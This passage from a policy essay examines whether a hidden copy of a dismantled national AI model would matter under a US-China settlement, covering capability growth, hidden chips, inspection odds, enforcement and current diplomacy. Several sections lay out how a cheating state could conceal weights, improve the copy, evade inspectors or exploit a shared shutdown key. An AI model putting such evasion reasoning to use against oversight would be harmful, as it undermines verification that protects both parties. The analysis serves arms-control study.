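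With so many more chips, the successor could in principle follow any plan open to the hidden model, on a larger scale. This reasoning, known as strategy stealing, works well when both sides want more of the same thing, such as money or scientific results. It works less well if the successor doesn't know it has an opponent. It also works less well if the hidden model only wants to destroy something, such as a power station, because copying a plan to sabotage the station wouldn't protect it.

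The ratio of 500 to one is also a poor guide to how much work the smaller side could do. A server can handle many tasks at once. If each handled 30, the hidden cluster could work on 37,500 tasks at a time, day and night, which is comparable to the workforce of the Soviet biological weapons programme. A single hidden server with 30 tasks would be closer to the staff of a small office. The successor's greater numbers are therefore reassuring if the hidden cluster's owner needs to outcompete it, but not if the owner's project needs only a fixed amount of work.

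### How fast a frozen model would fall behind

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. If a successor started level with a frozen model and kept up this pace, then after t months its horizon would be longer by a factor of

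2^(t / 3.6)

The table also shows a much slower successor, whose horizon doubles once a year.

| Time since the copy | Frozen model | Successor, doubling every 3.6 months | Successor, doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 1 year | 27 hours | 270 hours (7 working weeks) | 54 hours |
| 2 years | 27 hours | 2,700 hours (16 working months) | 108 hours |
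| 3 years | 27 hours | 28,000 hours (14 working years) | 216 hours (5 working weeks) |

At METR's pace, a successor that started level with the frozen model would have a tenfold lead after a year. The frozen model would still be just as useful for anything that hadn't changed.

One reason the trend may not continue is that it mostly reflects tasks whose results a computer can check. METR also gave models tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations the models designed were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A successor might therefore pull ahead quickly at writing and repairing software but more slowly at strategy.

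Growth may also slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on computing. That slowdown had not appeared by November, since doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year. At threefold a year, the successor's lead after three years would be 27-fold instead of a thousandfold.

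Even a thousandfold lead in task length wouldn't make a model a thousand times as powerful. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the analysis in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of progress.

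The settlement is the best reason to doubt that the trend would continue. Companies achieved this pace while racing each other with ever more chips, and the parties would be agreeing to end that race. They might deliberately hold the successor back. The AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and Astral Codex Ten explains that this includes a pause from the mid-2030s, with AI at about the level of the most gifted humans. During such a pause, a hidden copy would fall no further behind, and it would catch up if it kept improving.

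### When attack is cheaper than defence

A defender has to protect everything important, while an attacker may need only one weak point. Suppose a country has 10,000 essential computer systems, and each has a probability p of containing a weakness that the hidden model could find and use. The probability that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^10,000

If the successor has made the systems so secure that p is one in 10,000, this is still 63%. To get it down to 1%, the successor would have to reduce p to one in a million.

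With the same numbers, the defender's odds are much better if the attacker has to succeed many times. With p at one in 10,000, the probability that five or more systems have a usable weakness is 0.4%. One hidden copy might therefore cause a serious incident but be unable to cripple a country. The calculation assumes that weaknesses are independent, which is optimistic because many organisations use the same software and one flaw can expose them all.

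In a response to *AI 2027*, Gatlen argues that a lead of a few months could make one AI system far more capable than another, but that the weaker one could still do catastrophic harm. For example, it might persuade its government to threaten or bomb the other side's data centres. Better software on the stronger side would not prevent that.

Defenders have one advantage over a frozen model: its abilities are fixed. Before deleting its national model, each side could use it to find flaws in its own networks, then repair them. A rival's model of similar ability would probably find many of the same flaws, so a hidden copy of that model would lose much of its value before anyone could use it. But repairs take time because people have to install them, and some old equipment can't be repaired.

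Using the copy also risks revealing it. If each operation had a 5% chance of exposing the owner, 20 operations would together have a 64% chance. The owner would therefore have reason to save the copy for one important moment. This would make the copy harder to find but give the defenders more time to prepare.

### Improving the hidden copy

The owner could keep improving the hidden model. Barnett warns that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress in algorithms just by running, without a large training run.

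AI already appears to speed up such work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check the estimate very well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's researchers also had far more chips for experiments than a hidden project would.

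In a year, 10,000 H100s could complete about six training runs of GPT-4's size. Five million could do 500 times as much. But Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The time needed to make up a factor of 500 is then between

ln 500 / ln 60 ≈ 1.5 years and ln 500 / ln 3 ≈ 5.7 years

After that time, the hidden cluster could train a model that would have needed all five million chips on the day of signing. The successor would have improved too, so the hidden side might not have caught up. But it could have a model much more dangerous than the one it hid.

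This calculation assumes that the hidden project benefits from new algorithms as fast as the whole industry has in the past. The project probably couldn't keep up that pace alone, but the joint system would help. The owner's researchers would learn the joint system's methods by working on it. As a legitimate user, the owner could also train the hidden copy on the joint system's answers, and inspectors would find this hard to tell from ordinary use.

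The AI Futures Project is less worried about hidden chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, it calculates that a secret project with 1.5% of a country's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. By a simple calculation, though, such a project has a 67th of the computing power, and threefold efficiency gains each year would make up that factor in just under four years. The shorter figure is the time needed to train what was once a leading model, which is easier than overtaking rivals that have also improved. The longer estimate also assumes a plan in which both countries' monitored AI systems keep improving for years.

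### Leverage, reserve and the off switch

A weaker system can be valuable to its owner even if it would lose a fight. Gatlen gives an invented example in which a conflict between two AI systems has a 50% chance of destroying both, a 40% chance of leaving the stronger in control, and a 10% chance of leaving the weaker in control. Both would do better with an enforceable lottery that gives the stronger system an 80% chance of control and the weaker a 20% chance, with the loser deleted. The weaker system's chance of control is then twice what it was in the fight, because it could threaten to ruin the outcome for both.

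The owner of a hidden copy could try to bargain in the same way, for instance by demanding a greater say over the joint system. But making the threat would reveal that the owner had cheated, and the other side might respond with sanctions or force. Gatlen also doubts that anyone could enforce such a bargain. A vague hint might be more useful to the owner than an open threat, since the other side would have to worry about a copy it couldn't prove existed.

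A hidden copy would also insure its owner in case the joint system proved unsafe or the agreement collapsed. If the chance of such a failure were 3% a year, it would be 26% over ten years. After a failure, the owner would have a working model while the other side had only open-weight models, though these might be better than the old copy by then if people had been free to improve them. A government could keep a copy for this reason without planning to attack, but its rival could not know that.

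The owner of a hidden copy might even be able to cause the failure. With a split encryption key, either party can shut the successor down. This is a safeguard for an honest party, but the owner of a hidden copy could use it to become the only party with an advanced national model. The successor's size and ability would then make no difference. Giving a third key share to a neutral state would remove this option.

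### The first days and the later years

A hidden copy would be most valuable just after the exchange. The joint successor would be new, so its lead over the old models might be small. It might even be worse than them at military tasks, if its designers had left out those abilities. It would have had little time to strengthen either side's defences, and the honest side would have no national system of its own to fall back on.

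The changeover would also temporarily reduce the number of chips in use. Suppose the parties switched off 90% of the world's chips while they converted them, and a cheat had hidden 5%. The hidden chips would have half as much computing power as all those still running openly. Once the parties switched the rest back on, the hidden chips would have only about a twentieth as much. A plan that seemed safe when judged by the final numbers could therefore be dangerous for several months during the changeover.

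The parties could avoid much of this danger by deleting the old models last. They would first stop improving their national models, build the successor, and run it on a large number of chips for some months. With six months of progress at METR's pace, the successor would have a time horizon about three times as long as the old models' when they were deleted, and would already have repaired many weaknesses. The drawback is a longer period in which either side could leave the agreement with its national model intact.

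After several years, the original copy would matter less than anything its owner had built from it. Hidden chips that the owner could not replace would wear out, but better algorithms would let the remaining ones do more. Inspectors might also become less careful if they found nothing for a long time. The danger could therefore fall during the first few years and rise again later, particularly if the parties kept the joint system at a fixed level.

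### A few hidden bombs

Strategists have had a similar argument about nuclear disarmament. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, pointed out that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of a refrigerator. He thought only the fear of a whistleblower could make a government doubt that it could hide the plutonium successfully. A responsible government would make sure it had some plutonium available for a crisis, and would have to assume that other governments had done the same.

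Ten extra bombs make little difference between two countries that already have thousands, but they give a country a monopoly if everyone else has none. Schelling expected every serious crisis in a disarmed world to set off a race to rearm, in which "whoever gets the first few weapons will coerce or preempt". The winner might attack its rivals' laboratories before they could finish a bomb, or demand that they let its inspectors in. Schelling concluded that a disarmed world would be a "nervous world", less stable than one in which the great powers kept some weapons.

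Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, replied that Schelling had exaggerated what a handful of bombs can do. They can destroy cities, but wars end when armies face defeat, and a few bombs are not very good at bringing that about. Bollfrass also argued that a disarmed world would have strong arrangements for punishing violations, including a swift conventional response, so a government would weigh the consequences before rearming. Bollfrass held that only the United States and Russia could conceivably hide enough material, and that they would have disarmed only after their relations had improved.

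The reply is persuasive about long wars but less so about coercion, since a government threatened with the loss of one city might well give in. It is also partly circular. Bollfrass reasons that the major powers would never have disarmed unless they had already accepted that a few bombs don't decide wars. Likewise, two states that signed an AI settlement would presumably believe that the successor could handle a hidden copy, but they could be wrong.

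Unlike nuclear abolition in Schelling's disarmed world, the AI settlement would replace the dismantled systems with a stronger joint one. A better comparison is a world in which a shared authority keeps a large arsenal and one country has hidden a few bombs. By Schelling's reasoning, those bombs would matter much less than in a disarmed world, provided that the authority would act against the cheat. If the cheat could veto the joint system's decisions or switch it off, the disarmed world would be the right comparison.

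Schelling also suggested measuring a government's latent capability by how many weapons it could produce and how soon, rather than by whether it has one today. The table applies this measure to a terabyte-sized model, with eight chips per copy. The last row assumes two million chips, roughly China's share of the world total at the end of 2025.

| What the owner does | H100-equivalents | Copies | Time needed | Would the other side notice? |
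|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loads the model onto one hidden server | 8 | 1 | Hours | Probably not |
| Uses a hidden cluster | 10,000 | 1,250 | Hours to days | Perhaps |
| Expels inspectors from one declared site | 100,000 | 12,500 | Days | At once |
| Seizes every chip in the country | 2 million | 250,000 | Days to weeks | At once |

The last two rows show why a drive could matter even to a state with no hidden chips. The owner could leave the agreement openly, break the seals and load the old model onto its declared chips. The other side could seize its own chips too, but it would have only an open-weight model to run on them, and training a replacement could take months. Chips that can physically run only the joint successor would prevent this breakout, if both sides trusted them. Without such chips, the parties could at least destroy the spare chips instead of sealing them.

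### What the answer depends on

| Condition | A copy matters little if | A copy matters a great deal if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | The successor is well ahead and still improving | The successor is new, or the parties have capped it |
| Available chips | The owner has a few servers and can't seize more | The owner has a large hidden cluster, or can load the model onto declared chips |
| Detection and defence | The successor protects both sides' important networks, and neither side can disable it alone | The parties keep it off their military networks, or either can switch it off |
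| Elapsed time | A few years have passed and the owner has not improved the copy | The exchange has just happened, or the owner has had many years to build on the copy |

One unfavourable condition can be enough to make a hidden copy matter, even if the other three are favourable. A large capability gap, for example, doesn't protect a side whose rival can switch the successor off. If all four are favourable, a hidden copy would probably be about as dangerous as a serious criminal or terrorist threat, but not enough to defeat the other side. In the first months after a hurried exchange, though, a hidden copy could decide which side wins.

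The third condition may be the hardest for rivals to meet. The successor would need access to a military network to defend it, and a government that suspects its rival of tampering with the joint system will be reluctant to grant that access. If both governments refuse, their military networks will have less protection than their banks and power stations.

The first condition conflicts with another aim of the settlement, because a successor that keeps improving quickly makes old copies obsolete but may also become harder for people to control. Holding it at a safer level gives a hidden project time to catch up. The parties could cap the successor's general abilities while continuing to improve its defensive skills, though finding and repairing a weakness takes largely the same knowledge as exploiting one.

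## How much certainty would be enough to sign

No inspection will prove that a rival has kept nothing. A government therefore has to decide how much doubt it can accept, given what a hidden copy of an AI system could do and what is likely to happen without an agreement.

### Combining imperfect checks

Before any inspection, a government will have some estimate of the chance that its rival is cheating, based on intelligence, past conduct and what the rival stands to gain. A clean inspection should lower the estimate, by an amount that depends on how often the inspectors would have missed a real violation. If honest parties always pass, the rule is

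odds of a violation afterwards = odds beforehand × m

where m is the share of such violations that the inspectors miss.

The following example uses invented numbers. An analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the rival has a hidden cluster of chips, a 10% chance that it has only a hidden drive, and an 80% chance that it is complying. Inspectors catch 90% of clusters and 5% of drives. Out of 1,000 such rivals, 100 would have a cluster, and 10 of those would pass the inspection. Another 100 would have only a drive, and 95 of those would pass. All 800 compliant rivals would pass too. Of the 905 that pass, 10 have a cluster (1.1%) and 95 have only a drive (10.5%).

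The inspectors ruled out most of the possible hidden clusters but hardly any of the possible hidden drives. As a result, the estimated chance of a hidden drive has gone up slightly.

| Evidence | Hidden cluster | Hidden drive | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before inspection | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| One clean inspection | 1.1% | 10.5% | 88.4% |
| Ten clean inspections with unrelated misses | Nearly 0 | 7.0% | 93.0% |
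| Ten clean inspections with the same blind spot | 1.1% | 10.5% | 88.4% |
| One clean inspection and ten years without a report from staff | Less than 0.1% | 6.7% | 93.3% |

Repeating the same kind of inspection usually doesn't help, because each inspection tends to miss what the others missed. If inspectors catch 5% of drives because one owner in twenty carelessly leaves the drive in a data centre, the other nineteen will pass every inspection. Better methods for finding clusters don't help with drives either. Even if inspectors caught every cluster, the chance of a hidden drive would still be 10.6%.

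Reports from insiders help more than the other checks. The last row assumes that five people know about a drive and 50 about a cluster, and that each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in any year, which is optimistic. Even then, the chance of a hidden drive falls only to 6.7% after a decade. To bring it down to 1%, the checks together would have to catch about 92% of hidden drives, and no known combination comes close.

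The result also depends on the starting estimate, which inspectors can't supply. An analyst who began with a 40% chance of a drive and a 10% chance of a cluster would still put the chance of a drive at 43% after the same clean inspection. Two advisers who accept the same inspection findings could therefore disagree about whether to sign.

Whether 10.5% is too much depends on the stakes. Let B be how much better off a government would be under an honoured agreement than with no agreement, and L how much worse off it would be if the rival cheated. After one clean inspection, going ahead is worthwhile on average if

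800 × B > 105 × L

or if L is less than about 7.6 times B. Finding the last ten clusters would raise that limit only to 8.4. A government that expects an unrestrained AI race to end in disaster has a large B and can accept much more doubt than one that expects to win the race. Making a hidden copy less harmful reduces L, and may be easier than finding the copy.

### Any violation, or one that matters

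Arms control negotiators have used two standards for verification. The stricter one requires a good chance of detecting any violation, however small. The other requires detecting militarily important violations in time to respond, and American governments have usually preferred it for treaties they wanted to ratify. Paul Nitze, a veteran American negotiator, gave the best-known version of this second standard to the Senate in 1988, when it was considering the INF Treaty. He said in effect that the United States should find out about any militarily important Soviet violation early enough to deny the Soviet Union the benefit.

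By this standard, a few missiles missing from an inventory need not ruin a treaty. Critics worry that small violations add up, and that overlooking them encourages larger ones.

The IAEA uses numerical goals for a similar idea. Its inspectors aim to notice if 8 kilograms of plutonium goes missing, about enough for a first bomb, and to do so within about a month if the plutonium is ready for use.

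The parties to a dismantlement agreement could require that inspectors be able to find a hidden cluster of chips before it could finish a large training run. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about two months for a run of GPT-4's size, so inspectors would have to find it within that time. They would have 20 months to find a cluster of 1,000.

Even a single copy of a model's weights may matter militarily, and its owner can load it within hours. In that case, the more lenient standard is no easier to meet than the strict one. To avoid this, the parties would need a joint system strong enough to withstand whatever one copy could do.

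### Three inspections or seven

The best-known dispute about acceptable doubt arose in early 1963, as the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so each side would need to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three visits a year, and the United States was asking for seven (Daley, *Proving the Negative*, 2026).

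Neither number was a scientific finding. Suppose, for illustration, that a country had 50 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random. If the country carried out one secret test that year, inspectors would have a 6% chance of reaching its site with three visits and a 14% chance with seven. If it carried out five, the chance of reaching at least one site would be 28% with three visits and 55% with seven. Inspectors could improve these odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but they might also reach the right site and find no proof. More visits steadily improve the odds, but no particular number makes a ban verifiable.

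Daley describes each number as a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Khrushchev feared that inspectors would spy, while President John F. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate's votes. They also disagreed about how inspectors would work, so compromising on five inspections might not have been enough to reach an agreement.

The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The two countries then carried out more than a thousand underground tests. Rejecting an imperfectly verified ban therefore had a downside too, which is easy to overlook when people debate only the risk of cheating.

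Technical uncertainty also helped opponents of a test ban. A country could in theory muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which makes the tremor much weaker. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of verification politics, explains that opponents emphasised the assumptions under which muffling would be easy, while supporters emphasised how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed. Both sides had real technical arguments, but the science didn't settle which standard to apply. Opponents of an AI agreement would have an even easier case to make, because anyone can imagine someone hiding a storage drive in a safe.

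### Inspection that exposes too much

A government might try to reduce its doubt by demanding more access, but its rival has security reasons to refuse. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is so rare. Inspections have to show that a state is complying, but the access they require can also reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access would reassure one side and be safe for the other to allow. In many rivalries, no such level exists.

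The cases include the interwar great powers, the Cold War, and Iraq, where American intelligence used the UN inspections of the 1990s to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services.

The problem is worse when permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building. Daley cites a comparison by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe between missile silos and biotechnology. Silos are easy to recognise from outside, while the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI resembles both, because a large data centre is easy to see but its chips may do commercial research one day and intelligence analysis the next. An inspector checking for forbidden training could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

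Privacy-preserving checks can greatly reduce what inspections reveal about declared data centres. A sealed computer that repeats a calculation and reports only "pass" reveals almost nothing about an operator who always passes, while an open daily report of chip use reveals much more. Daley warns that even summary figures, collected over time, could show when a laboratory runs experiments or how often its chips fail. An analyst could combine these figures with satellite images, hiring data and publications, and future AI might extract more from the stored data than anyone expects today.

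Daley's remedy is a design requirement called filterability. Inspectors would receive only what they need to judge compliance, and the inspected party could check what the inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley says that whether this would work against a hostile state is conjecture.

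Dismantlement would partly ease the conflict, because if both sides design the joint successor, neither has much to hide about the work on converted chips. Old training methods and any military computing that the agreement allowed would remain sensitive.

Privacy-preserving checks don't help with hidden drives, however, because they only work on declared objects. To find an undeclared drive, inspectors would have to search safes, offices and military headquarters, where they could see almost everything else a state wants to protect. Coe and Vaynman's argument therefore still applies fully to model weights, but engineers have a reasonable chance of weakening it for chips.

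Daley adds that these difficulties can reinforce one another. Fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents in the other country use that doubt to demand a higher standard, and meeting it requires more intrusive inspections, which revive the fear of spying. Better AI analysis helps inspectors find violations, but it can also worsen this cycle by letting them infer more secrets from the same data. Daley suggests that a panel trusted by both sides test claims about evasion under agreed conditions and publish how uncertain the results are, so that new objections would need evidence. This might slow the cycle, but it depends on finding such a panel.

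### What would have to follow a violation

Detecting a violation achieves little if the violator expects no consequences. The American strategist Fred Iklé made this point in his 1961 article *After Detection—What?*, and the history of the INF Treaty later supported it. The United States took eleven years from the first signs of a Russian violation to leave the treaty.

A simple calculation shows how much a response has to do. If inspectors catch a violation with probability d, the cheat gains G when it escapes and loses P when it is caught, then cheating doesn't pay on average if

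d × P > (1 − d) × G

The penalty needs to be only a ninth of the gain if the chance of catching a cluster is 90%, but 19 times the gain if the chance of catching a drive is 5%. Trade sanctions might be enough if the drive is worth little to its owner. If the owner expects it to bring a decisive advantage, no penalty that a rival would carry out is large enough.

Very heavy penalties would also fall on governments that did not intend to cheat. In the invented example, if inspectors wrongly accused 2% of honest states, about one accusation in seven would be false. An engineer might also have kept a copy against orders. It would make sense to let a government report a newly discovered copy without penalty, and to respond to a first alarm with a challenge inspection instead of a punishment.

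Daley proposes that violations confirmed by inspectors bring escalating consequences, such as tighter inspections or suspended access to each other's markets. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach. Daley also wants monitoring to work during a model's training, because discovering the model after someone has finished and copied it is too late for a warning.

Under a dismantlement agreement, the speed of the response to cheating may matter more than its severity. A party that expelled inspectors and loaded its old model onto declared chips could have thousands of copies running within days, and a tariff would not stop it. A credible response would have to make those copies less valuable. The honest side would need to keep using the joint system, add chips to it quickly, and cut the cheat off from it, all without the cheat's consent. That rules out giving either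 party a veto over enforcement or a switch that turns off the whole system.

Governments would also have to be willing to act on incomplete evidence, some of which they couldn't show to allies or voters without exposing an informant. If the response included military strikes, as some proposals for halting AI development have suggested, a government would have to consider whether a nuclear-armed rival would strike back. It might easily decide to tolerate a single drive, and the rival could expect this. Smaller responses that a government would carry out would probably deter the rival better than a threat of war that nobody believes.

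### Where US-China talks stand

The current talks between the United States and China have much more modest goals. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces them to the May 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing, and describes them as vulnerable to concerns about access and verification. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), Chinese officials say the first discussion took place in September as part of trade negotiations.

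Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The next round was due in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026; Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other.

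On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could be a useful start, because inspectors would need agreed tests to decide which models an agreement covers. But sharing test methods doesn't require either government to let the other test its models.

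Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent described an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) is less specific, reporting that Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Neither article mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

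None of the announced terms concerns dismantlement. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make accidents and misunderstandings less likely. She does not consider them arms control because they include no verification or enforcement. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories needed to keep their lead over China, which suggests a settlement is far away.

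Researchers have gone further than the governments. On 24 November, Shih and colleagues, a group that includes Chinese and Western authors, published a paper on how the two countries could verify shared AI safety commitments. It discusses approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and ways to jointly develop methods that both countries can trust. Its abstract says the methods vary in maturity and need further testing, and doesn't mention dismantlement.

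Joint technical work of this kind can come before a political agreement. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body that spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. Negotiators later built its ideas into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, though its sensors are already working. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast for another twenty-year effort and recommends short rounds of testing, which each country could begin separately. The tests would examine what a monitoring system can detect, what information it leaks and how soon it gives warning.
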